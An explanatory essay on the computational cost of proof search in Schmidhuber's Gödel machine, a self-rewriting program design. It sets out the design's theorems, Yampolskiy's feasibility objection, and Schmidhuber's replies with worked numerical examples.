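# The proof-search cost of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a limit on self-improvement

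## How a Gödel machine decides whether to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Critics, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, object that searching for such a proof takes so long that the machine would never improve in practice.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, posted the first description of the Gödel machine in September 2003. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves and used them to show that some true statements have no proof. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), which Schmidhuber wrote with Nivel, Thórisson and others, called the machine's proof search probably intractable. *Can Machines Design?* (2018) cites the AI researcher Laurent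 Orseau, who expected the machine to need an extreme amount of computation on any reasonably complex practical problem.

The design gets attention because it is a very pure case of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements also make it better at improving itself. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls it the "classical statement" of the idea. Many people who expect a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in a short time, expect recursive self-improvement to drive it. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presents the machine as in a certain sense a formal version of what the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion". The objection to the machine is about how long it takes to find a proof. Whether a proof exists and whether a system needs proofs to improve itself are separate questions,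 so the objection isn't necessarily one to fast takeoff, though the connection between the two ideas can make it look like one.

### The parts of the machine

In the December 2006 revision of Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the machine's software consists of two programs that run side by side. The solver acts in the world or works on tasks. It can be any ordinary program, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards), and it need not be good. The proof searcher looks for proofs that a change to the software would be useful. Both programs are in the same memory, and a rewrite can alter either.

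The searcher uses processor time even when it finds nothing. In a 2011 paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher in his group, described a version of the Gödel machine that programmers could build. It adds a scheduler, which switches the processor between solver and searcher. They suppose that the searcher takes about half the processor time until the first rewrite, and propose using a computer twice as fast to compensate.

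The machine's goal is a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the complete content of the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r(τ)* is the reward at time step *τ*, and *T* is the last step of the machine's life. *E* with the subscript *μ* is an expected value, an average over the ways the environment might react. The sum starts at the present step, so only future reward counts. Computation affects the expected reward because every instruction uses up some of the remaining steps and may also reduce the reward directly. This includes proof search, which takes steps that the solver could have used.

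Whether a rewrite is useful depends on when it is made. Suppose the solver earns 1 unit of reward per 1,000 steps and has a million steps left, so it will earn 1,000 units if nothing changes. A candidate rewrite would take 50,000 steps to install, with no reward in the meantime, and would then earn 1.2 units per 1,000 steps. The total with the rewrite would be 1,140 units, which is better than 1,000. With only 200,000 steps left, the same rewrite would earn 180 units, compared with 200 without it.

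To prove anything about *u*, the searcher needs premises. Schmidhuber puts these into the initial software as axioms:

- Hardware axioms give the rules by which each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms set the costs of instructions and physical actions, and fix which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the designer assumes about how inputs will depend on the machine's outputs.
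- Initial state axioms record what was in memory at the start, including the program's own code.
- Utility axioms define the goal *u*.

The axioms also include ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols. In one of Schmidhuber's sample reward axioms, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two bits of memory, which only outside input can change, are both 1. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, and programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code.

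Schmidhuber argues that any prior assumptions about the environment can be written as formal axioms, since "otherwise we could not write scientific papers about them". These assumptions can be as loose as "the environment follows some computable probability distribution" or as tight as complete predictability, but less follows from looser ones. A designer who knows little about the environment can therefore write correct axioms from which the searcher can prove very little.

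### One rewrite, step by step

The proof searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, instead of listing proofs directly. It gives each technique a limited share of the running time. For example, if the solver contains a slow sorting routine, the searcher might reach a technique that happens to produce a faster routine.

The searcher begins with an empty proof and an empty scratch area. The proof technique writes the new code into the scratch area, and the instruction *set-switchprog* then makes that code the candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The candidate is a program that carries out the change, so it can do anything from patching one routine to replacing the whole system.

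Next the proof technique builds its proof line by line. The instruction *get-axiom* adds an axiom, and *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, for instance to derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". If the rule does not fit the lines, the machine interrupts the technique. Another instruction deletes lines to free memory.

Another instruction, *state2theorem*, reads part of the memory and adds what it finds as a theorem with a time stamp. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls it at step 7,770,000. The reading takes 5,555 steps, so the resulting theorem is that bits 6 to 9 read 1001 at step 7,775,555. He allows this shortcut because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn what it outputs.

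Only six instructions can affect the proof, and none of them can insert a line that does not follow from the axioms or from observation. This makes a finished proof trivial to verify, so all the difficulty lies in finding one.

The sixth instruction is *check*. It looks at the last line of the proof and tests whether that line has the form of the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

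The *switchbit* is a single bit in memory, initially 0, and the symbol ⊕ means "the same state, except that this bit has the value shown". The left side is the expected utility if the bit is 1 at time *t₁* and the machine hands control to the candidate rewrite. The right side is the expected utility if the bit is 0 and the machine carries on as before, which includes more work by the solver, more searching, and any other rewrites the searcher would find later.

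The proof technique only has to establish which side is larger, without calculating either. For a faster sorting routine, that may be much easier than calculating the machine's lifetime reward.

The theorem must refer to a slightly later time, *t₁*, because the machine's state keeps changing while a proof is found and checked. If *t₁* is too close when *check* runs, the instruction exits and the machine continues as before. Otherwise, *check* sets the bit to 1, waits until *t₁* has passed, and transfers control to the candidate. This is the only way the candidate can gain control. It may then overwrite the solver, the axioms and the proof searcher, but not hardware such as the clock.

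The machine may even replace its utility function, provided it proves that the change is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber expects modest changes to be easier to justify than total ones. He gives the example of an agent who has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can show that it should change its plans, leave now and settle the details later.

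### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem (Theorem 4.1) addresses the concern that a machine that accepts the first rewrite it can justify might take a small improvement and miss a much larger one a little further off. If the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function that can be written down formally, whenever the machine rewrites itself because it has proved a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

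The proof is short. At time *t₁* the machine either runs the current candidate or keeps searching. Suppose waiting for a better candidate had the higher expected utility. The right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of waiting, so it would be larger than the left-hand side. The inequality would then be false, and the searcher could not have proved it.

Suppose, continuing with the earlier numbers, that after another 100,000 steps the searcher would find a second rewrite, which also takes 50,000 steps to install but earns 1.5 units per 1,000 steps. Waiting for it yields 100 units during the search and 1,275 afterwards, for a total of 1,375. Installing the 1.2-unit rewrite now and the 1.5-unit rewrite later yields 1,320, because the machine spends 50,000 steps on installation twice. The target theorem for the 1.2-unit rewrite is therefore false, so the machine will not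 make that rewrite, even though it is better than never changing anything.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also states the theorem as a comparison between starting the present rewrite and letting the searcher continue. This comparison is narrower than the word "global" suggests, because it covers only the alternatives that this particular searcher would reach within the machine's lifetime, in the order it would reach them. A better rewrite that the searcher would never reach does not count against the one it has found. Whether a rewrite is optimal also depends on the utility function, and Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a machine with a badly chosen goal will make rewrites that are optimal for that goal.

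For its rewrites to really help, a Gödel machine needs axioms that are true of its hardware and environment. Consistency is not enough, since axioms can be free of contradictions and still describe them incorrectly.

The theorem also gives no bound on how long the first proof will take. It guarantees only that if the machine rewrites itself, the rewrite is optimal in the sense above. It therefore holds even for a machine whose searcher never proves a target theorem during the machine's lifetime. Such a machine runs its original solver throughout, slowed down by the searcher.

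Some rewrites are useful but cannot be proved so. Schmidhuber accepts this as a consequence of Gödel's work, and his machine ignores such rewrites. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove the closely related result that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it must always finish with a yes or a no. For any such check, they construct a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the verdict is yes and well if it is no, so the check is wrong either way. The Gödel machine keeps its guarantee against bad rewrites but passes over some good ones.

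The loss is larger for a real machine, which has limited time and memory. Schmidhuber (2009) concedes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that such a machine gets no benefit from a rewrite unless it can prove the rewrite useful within those limits. It therefore misses useful rewrites whose proofs exist but take too long to find.

### What has been built

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. When Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published their 2011 paper, they knew of no full implementation, and their own was in progress. They had written a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and a programming language in which running code can inspect and change itself. They also found gaps in the original description, which left unclear, for example, how the machine's memory should encode the reward function and the model of the environment. A sum over future time steps was awkward to program, so they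 replaced the time steps with an explicit representation of what the program will do next. Their version of the target theorem compares "wait until time *t*, then run the candidate" with "run the scheduler as usual".

By October 2013, the project had made more progress on self-inspection than on proof. In the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described a platform called Sleight, on which a program can examine and modify its own running state. On an average desktop computer, the program had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so, and Steunebrink regarded this part of the problem as solved. He called the Gödel machine itself "currently ongoing work" and was still encoding the system's operating rules within a program that the system runs.

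He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which is a problem for a machine that must rely on the proofs its rewritten self will produce. He also wondered how existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover. In the same interview he said he was hedging his bets by working on AERA, an architecture that grows from a small seed program by learning and does not require such proofs. Two months later, Nivel and colleagues reported that a prototype of AERA had learned to take part in spoken and gestural dialogue by watching people.

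No one has fully implemented a Gödel machine. *Can Machines Design?* proposed one for design tasks in 2018 but did not build it. More recent systems called Gödel machines have dropped the proof requirement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls it "impractical" and instead keeps a self-modification if it did better in tests. Its coding agents edit their own code, and the system stores the resulting versions in a growing archive from which it picks parents for the next round. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, stay a little closer to the original. They require a statistical certificate for each change and limit the total risk of a wrong acceptance over the whole sequence of changes, but they acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof.

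## What the search for a proof costs

The simplest way to find a proof is to list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. This brute-force method takes time exponential in the length of the proof. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ binary strings of up to *l* bits, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) estimates that checking whether one of them is a valid proof takes on the order of $l^2$ steps. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, the search takes roughly $10^{307}$ steps. A computer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about $10^{282}$ years.

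### How the proof searcher divides its time

To find proofs faster, Schmidhuber's machine searches through proof techniques, which are programs that print proofs, instead of searching through the proofs themselves. A short proof technique can print a very long proof, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of π, so this search can reach some long proofs much sooner.

Schmidhuber's proof searcher, Method 5.1 in the paper, adapts the universal search that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of *l* bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time. In the Gödel machine, the designer assigns each proof technique *w* a probability *P(w)*, the initial bias, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. His example is $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$, where *K* is the number of different instructions in the programming language and *l(w)* is the number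 of instructions in *w*. Each additional instruction divides the probability by *K*.

The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, the searcher takes every technique with *P(w)* of at least $2^{-i}$ and runs it for $2^i P(w)$ steps, or until it halts or hits an error. It then wipes the scratch area and goes on to the next technique. If no technique triggers a rewrite, phase *i* + 1 starts everything again with twice the time. For three techniques with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the step limits are:

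| Phase | *P* = 1/2 | *P* = 1/4 | *P* = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not run | not run |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | not run |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 512 | 256 | 128 |

Suppose only the third technique leads to a proof, and it needs 100 steps. It first gets that many in phase 10.

In general, a technique that needs *f* steps succeeds in the first phase where

$$2^i P(w) \ge f, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 2^i \ge \frac{f}{P(w)}$$

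Since $2^i$ doubles from one phase to the next, it is less than $2f/P(w)$ when this happens. Phase *i* takes at most $2^i$ steps, because the probabilities sum to at most 1. The phases up to and including this one therefore take fewer than $2 \cdot 2^i$ steps in total, which is less than $4f/P(w)$. Wiping the scratch area adds at most about the same number of steps. So the search takes about *f/P(w)* steps, within a small factor, unless some other technique finds a usable proof first.

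By Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1, the proof searcher is asymptotically optimal. If a technique *w* proves statements of difficulty *k* in *f(k)* steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times *f(k)*, and the constant 1/*P(w)* does not depend on *k*. For someone solving ever harder problems of one kind, the constant eventually matters less than the growth of *f(k)*. But a Gödel machine has to find its first proof within a single lifetime, so the constant may matter more than anything else.

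### A worked example

A proof technique of 100 bits is a very short program, about 17 instructions long in a language with 64 possible instructions. If each bit halves the probability, *P(w)* is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. If the technique needs a million steps to produce its proof, the search takes about $10^{36}$ steps. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, this is some 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

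The result depends very strongly on the length of the technique:

| Length of technique | Steps to find the proof | Time at $10^{18}$ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $10^{18}$ | 1 second |
| 60 bits | $10^{24}$ | 13 days |
| 80 bits | $10^{30}$ | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | $10^{36}$ | 40 billion years |

A computer a million times faster would only make up for 20 additional bits.

If the designer had given the same 100-bit technique a probability of one in a thousand, the search would take about $10^9$ steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Only the initial bias has changed. But at most a thousand techniques can have a probability that high, so the designer must already have a good idea of which ones will work. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes the same trade-off for learning systems in general: a strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and methods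 without one fail on problems of any real size. Hall presents this as an argument against unlimited self-improvement but does not accept it in the end. He thinks a community of researchers can search through many biases until one fits.

Searching through techniques can still be far faster than brute force. If the 100-bit technique prints a proof of 10,000 bits, brute force would take about $10^{3018}$ steps to reach it, compared with $10^{36}$ for the search through techniques. This advantage disappears if no short technique produces the proof. The searcher must then find a program that more or less contains the full proof, which is no easier than finding the proof directly.

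### Hutter's methods and the size of the constants

Two designs by Marcus Hutter, who worked at IDSIA alongside Schmidhuber, also depend on proof search and have similar costs. The first, HSEARCH, speeds up any program whose task has a formal definition, such as a slow routine for multiplying matrices. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs in order of length, looking for a proof that some other program computes the same thing within a stated time. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the best limit so far. Hutter proves that for any program *p* with such a proof, the total time is at most

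$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is the proven limit on the running time of *p* for input *x*, and $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input.

Levin's search multiplies the running time by a huge number, while HSEARCH multiplies it by only 5 but adds a huge number. This added constant $c_p$ is about $40 \cdot 2^{l+1} \cdot l^2$ for a proof of *l* bits, because HSEARCH has to list all the proofs up to that length. For 1,000 bits it is around $10^{309}$ steps. Hutter admits that this "somewhat spoils the practical applicability". HSEARCH comes within a factor of about 5 of the best provable program only on inputs larger than anyone will ever have.

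The second design, AIXI(*t*,*l*), is an agent that acts in an unknown environment. Before its first action, it writes out all $2^L$ binary strings of length *L* and keeps those that prove that some program of at most *l* bits never overestimates its own future reward. In every cycle after that, it runs each program with such a proof for up to *t* steps and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Schmidhuber puts the setup time at the order of $L \cdot 2^L$, as does Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives $L^2 \cdot 2^L$, because checking each string takes about $L^2$ steps. The difference hardly matters, since for *L* = 1,000 the totals are $10^{304}$ and $10^{307}$, both far too large to be feasible. Hutter calls the procedure "blind exhaustive search". A Gödel machine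 at least has a solver that can earn rewards while the search goes on.

Schmidhuber estimates that the constants hidden in Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far greater than $10^{1000}$. He gives no derivation, but the figure is easy to reach, since $2^L$ passes $10^{1000}$ when *L* is about 3,300 bits, or some 400 typed characters. He uses the estimate to criticize methods that can never change their own search procedure. But his own machine starts with a searcher of the same family, and is limited by that searcher's speed until it proves that a rewrite is worth making.

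### Whether every search method must be slow

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives some reason to doubt that a cleverer search method could avoid so much computation in every case. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length belongs to the class of problems called NP, because a proposed proof can be checked quickly. The task is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Kurt Gödel asked about the difficulty of this task in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann.

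Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. If P and NP are different, every search method will be slow on some statements. If they are equal, some proof technique finds short proofs in a time that grows only moderately with their length. By Theorem 5.1, Schmidhuber's searcher would match that technique's speed up to the factor 1/*P(w)*, which could still be extremely large.

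NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't determine how hard a particular machine's target theorems are to prove. Some are easy. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the solver is AIXI(*t*,*l*), still running its endless setup in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. With suitably simple axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the setup and start pressing the lever. One can also construct situations in which no target theorem has a proof. Most realistic cases lie between these extremes, and nobody has measured how long useful proofs would be for a machine with a realistic task.

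### Yampolskiy's objection

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes two ways a system might discover improvements to itself. The first is a "brute force based approach" that uses Levin's search. The system considers all possible source code up to some size and selects the code that it can prove to be an improvement. He calls this theoretically optimal and certain to find a superior solution if one exists, but "not computationally feasible in practice". He counts the Gödel machine as a variant of this approach. In the second, a system with some scientific competence engineers and tests its own replacement. He considers it an open question whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one, but he does not call this second approach infeasible.

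Yampolskiy repeats the objection almost word for word in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference paper from the same year. He adds that Schmidhuber devised the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, and that one of them, which keeps or undoes self-modifications according to measured results, had already solved complex tasks. So he objects to the search for proofs, not to self-modifying programs in general.

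Yampolskiy does not calculate the cost, although he does warn elsewhere in the longer paper that asymptotic notation can hide large constant factors. With the cost filled in, his argument might go as follows:

1. A Gödel machine changes its software only after its searcher has proved the target theorem for the change.
2. With the initial searcher, finding a proof by means of technique *w* takes about *f/P(w)* steps.
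3. For every rewrite worth having, and every technique that proves its target theorem, *f/P(w)* is far greater than the number of steps available to the machine.
4. Therefore the machine will not make any worthwhile rewrite in practice.

The first premise is true by design, and the second follows from Method 5.1 for as long as the initial searcher is in place. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is an empirical claim. The worked example shows that it can easily be true under a uniform bias, where 100 bits are already too many, but false under a well-informed bias, which reduces the same search to seconds. The conclusion follows only if the third premise holds for all worthwhile rewrites, including small ones that would merely speed up the searcher.

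Yampolskiy's description of the machine is slightly off in two respects. First, a Gödel machine searches through proof techniques, each of which writes its own candidate rewrite, rather than through all possible source code. The search time therefore depends on the length of the technique, and the machine can find a very long rewrite quickly if a short program generates both the rewrite and its proof. Second, the machine may miss a superior solution, because it can only find improvements that follow from its axioms and whose proofs it reaches in time. Yampolskiy's objection still holds after both corrections, since the search time is still exponential, though in the length of the technique, and the theoretical guarantee is weaker than he allows.

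### Other objections to relying on proofs

Some researchers reject proof-based self-improvement for reasons other than search time. Nivel and Thórisson argued in *Self-Programming* (2009) that a system has to rewrite itself by experiment, modelling its own parts and updating those models from experience. Yampolskiy's summary, that they consider this the only tractable approach, makes their view sound much like his own, but their main reason is that the axioms are difficult to write. A proof-based system needs a complete formal description of its problem and of the machine it runs on, and they think modern hardware and operating systems are too complex and change too quickly to be described this way. On this view, even an instant proof searcher would be of little use, because nobody could give it adequate premises.

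Schmidhuber considers it clear that any abstract hardware model can be fully axiomatized. Both sides could be right, since an abstract model may leave out much of what a real computer does. Nivel and Thórisson offer limited evidence that experiment works better. They describe a self-programming system, Loki, that controlled stage machinery in live theatre for a total of 20 days and adapted to changes in the script, but they did not formally evaluate it.

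Another reason for doing without proofs, according to Wu and colleagues, is that people judge learning systems by noisy measurements, from which it is hard to formally prove anything.

### Limits that more computing power would not remove

The proof search is limited by computing resources, so a fast enough computer would overcome this limit. Critics often mention it together with three other limits, due to Gödel, Rice and Löb, which would remain even with unlimited computing power.

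Gödel's limit is that some real improvements have no proof. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones. In their simplest model, a new program is an improvement if it halts and outputs 1 and the old program does not. If the old program runs forever, watching it can never confirm that it won't output 1, so no procedure can list all the real improvements, even given unlimited time. A procedure can, however, list everything that a fixed set of axioms proves. If only finitely many improvements lacked proofs, adding them to the list of proven improvements would make it complete, which is impossible.

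By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. Yampolskiy cites this as a problem for Levin-type searches, which must evaluate arbitrary programs, though he grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid it. A Gödel machine, however, needs only one proof about one rewrite. Schmidhuber also points out that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will deal with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

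Moser and colleagues also point out that a system can find an improvement by simulating every candidate, if the number of candidates is finite and the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. This works only for the limited score. They construct a series of updates that each give more correct answers within that number of steps but fewer overall.

By Löb's theorem, which Steunebrink named as a possible obstacle, a formal system that can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can already prove *S* itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this implication for every *S*. Suppose a candidate rewrite would install a faster proof searcher with the same axioms. The new searcher will later make its own rewrites, and the machine has to prove that the overall effect is good. The obvious argument is that the new searcher will act only on proven target theorems,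 and that proven target theorems are true. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving the second claim as a general principle, so it would have to find another argument. Schmidhuber says that any proof of a target theorem automatically covers all later self-modifications that the rewrite affects. This is compatible with Löb's theorem, which may make such proofs harder to find or rule some of them out.

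The difficulty may extend beyond machines that use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that use formal logic to reason about the source code of their future versions. They consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about code, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They think many features of their analysis probably have counterparts in systems that are not based on formal proofs.

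## Schmidhuber's replies, and how far each one goes

Schmidhuber accepts that proof search can be slow, and his papers contain several replies to the objection. Most of the replies date from 2003 to 2006, about ten years before Yampolskiy's papers. Nearly all are ways to make *f/P(w)* smaller, either by reducing the work a proof technique has to do or by raising its probability.

### The search is asymptotically optimal

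Theorem 5.1 compares growth rates as problems of one kind get harder. It puts no useful limit on the time needed to find a particular proof, because any finite time counts as a constant. If 1/*P(w)* were $10^{1000}$ instead of $10^{30}$, the theorem would still hold.

Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about other people's methods. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) compares Levin's and Hutter's searches to the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final, who may be only a constant factor slower than the winner. He adds that constants beyond $2^{500}$ make no sense in this universe. A slide in his *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms* (2017) has the equation $n^3 + 10^{1000} = n^3 + O(1)$, where *O*(1) means "some constant".

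Schmidhuber defends such constants by arguing that almost all problems are large. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018), he gives the example of finding the shortest route through *n* cities. If the best method takes $n^5$ steps, Hutter's takes about $n^5$ plus a constant, which hardly matters once *n* is large enough. But with a constant of $10^{1000}$, *n* would have to be about $10^{200}$ for $n^5$ to match it, and the observable universe contains only some $10^{80}$ atoms. Schmidhuber concedes in the same interview that the method is "not practical" for the comparatively small problems that people want to solve.

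This defence doesn't work for the Gödel machine's initial searcher, because the searcher's constant multiplies the running time, as in Levin's search. It therefore slows down large searches by the same factor as small ones.

Schmidhuber also has a stronger result that applies to finite times. He calls a searcher bias-optimal if it gives every candidate a share of the total time at least equal to the candidate's probability. The Gödel machine's searcher comes within a small factor of this. No searcher could give one candidate much more time without taking it from others, so for a given initial bias, dividing the time differently would gain little. Any large improvement has to come from a better bias or easier proofs.

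### The machine can rewrite its searcher

Levin's and Hutter's search procedures are fixed, so their constant overhead never changes. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, and Schmidhuber argues that nothing in principle prevents it from proving and exploiting drastic reductions in that overhead. If it does so early in its lifetime, he writes, the weakness of asymptotic optimality "need not be an issue any more".

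The original searcher must still find the first such proof, at the original speed. If the machine makes a series of rewrites, the total search time is about

$$\frac{f_1}{P_1(w_1)} + \frac{f_2}{P_2(w_2)} + \frac{f_3}{P_3(w_3)} + \dots$$

Here $P_1$ is the initial bias, $P_2$ is the bias after the first rewrite, and so on. Rewriting the searcher can shrink every term except the first. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's statement in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from about 2011, that the slowdown is potentially relevant "at least before the first" self-rewrite.

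How much a rewrite helps depends on its type. Schmidhuber expects that the machine will often keep its basic searcher and only speed up some subroutines or change the order in which it tries techniques. Doubling the speed of the whole searcher lets it reach techniques one bit longer in the same time. Getting from 60-bit techniques to 100-bit ones would take 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold speed-up.

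Changing the order can do far more, since a good enough bias reduces the search for a 100-bit technique from billions of years to seconds. But the machine must first prove that the new order is better, which means proving something about searches it has not yet done. Schmidhuber also suggests that a machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. To prove this, it would need axioms about the physical resources around it and enough time to find the proof.

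This reply works if there is a sequence of rewrites in which the first takes little computation to prove under the initial bias and each one makes the next feasible to prove. Nobody has shown whether a realistic machine would have such a sequence. Yampolskiy's conclusion requires that even the first rewrite is infeasible to prove.

### Some target theorems are easy

Schmidhuber gives two examples where the target theorem is easy to prove. In the first, the environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever. In the second, a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He thinks it may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worth the negligible time it takes to install, whatever the exact utility.

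One objection is that the machine might search for its whole life without proving that it should stop and rewrite itself. A target theorem compares the rewrite with everything that continued search might find, and in a complicated environment there may always be something better to look for.

The lever example avoids this difficulty because the reward is already at its maximum, so no later discovery could increase it. But it is a poor example of recursive self-improvement. Schmidhuber notes that in such environments the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and just repeat the rewarding action.

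The subroutine example is harder than it looks because a faster searcher raises the expected reward only if it finds a useful rewrite sooner or leaves more processor time for the solver. Suppose the searcher and the solver each use half the time, and the solver earns 1 unit of reward per 1,000 of its own steps. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install doubles the searcher's speed. The searcher can then do the same work in a quarter of the machine's time, which leaves three quarters for the solver and raises the machine's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 units per 1,000 total steps.

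Suppose the search will find a much better rewrite, after which the machine will earn 10 units per 1,000 steps. Installing the faster subroutine first delays that rewrite by 1,000 steps, which loses 10 units. The subroutine gains 0.25 units per 1,000 steps, so the machine needs 40,000 steps to make up the loss. The target theorem for the faster subroutine is therefore true only if the better rewrite is more than 40,000 steps away.

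The machine can't treat an early discovery as unlikely, because the expected value in its utility function averages over the environment's reactions, not over uncertainty about what its own search will find. It has to prove that no such discovery is coming soon, or that the delay would lose less utility. The obvious way to learn what the next 40,000 steps of search will produce is to run them. A proof may be quicker, but the example gives no reason to expect a short proof in general.

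Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with "≥" in place of ">", which lets the machine change itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The machine no longer has to prove a gain, but it must still rule out a harmful delay.

The objection shows that target theorems contain a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show that they are all unprovable. The machine only has to beat what its own searcher would find within the machine's lifetime, and some rewrites use so few resources to install that a rough upper bound on the value of waiting may be enough to prove the theorem.

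### Earlier proofs can help with later ones

If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the machine can reuse the technique that found the proof. Schmidhuber proposes doing this with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), a method for solving a sequence of tasks. OOPS permanently stores each program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs. The fresh programs can also call or copy anything in storage. A program's opening instructions can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow.

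Schmidhuber shows that OOPS takes at most about 8 times *k/P(p)* steps to find a program *p* that solves the current task in *k* steps. The factor of 8 arises because the search time doubles once when OOPS splits its time between continuing an old program and starting fresh, again when it repeatedly doubles the time limit, and again when it undoes the effects of failed programs. He expects the total factor, including hardware overheads, to be less than 100 on ordinary computers. The bound still contains 1/*P(p)*, but stored solutions can make *P(p)* much larger.

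He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short program that calls itself twice can generate all of these solutions. OOPS had to find such a program, and in a week on a personal computer it solved the puzzle for no more than three disks.

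Schmidhuber then tried giving OOPS 30 easier tasks first, which were to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos, for *n* up to 30. OOPS solved them all in about 0.3 days with a short program that calls itself. Two to three days later it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. Its first three instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, and the rest of the program uses several of those instructions. The whole run took four days.

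The probability of the Hanoi program depended heavily on what OOPS started with:

| Bias | Probability of the Hanoi program |
|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's initial settings alone | $4.5 \cdot 10^{-14}$ |
| The same, with the solution to the easier tasks | $9.3 \cdot 10^{-11}$ |
| Only the seven instructions needed, all equally likely | $1.2 \cdot 10^{-6}$ |

The easier tasks sped up the search by a factor of a thousand or more, from several years to a few days. Schmidhuber provided a lot of help by hand. He chose the training tasks, told the system the number of disks, represented the pegs by convenient numbers and raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He is open about this, and the last row of the table is his own calculation of what he could have achieved with hindsight.

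The experiment is good evidence that reuse can reduce the computation a search needs, but not that a machine can find proofs about its own improvement. OOPS tested each program by running it and checking the result, such as whether the first two pegs were empty. Schmidhuber wants a proof because a Gödel machine often can't test a rewrite this way: measuring the rewrite's effect on lifetime reward could take the rest of the machine's life.

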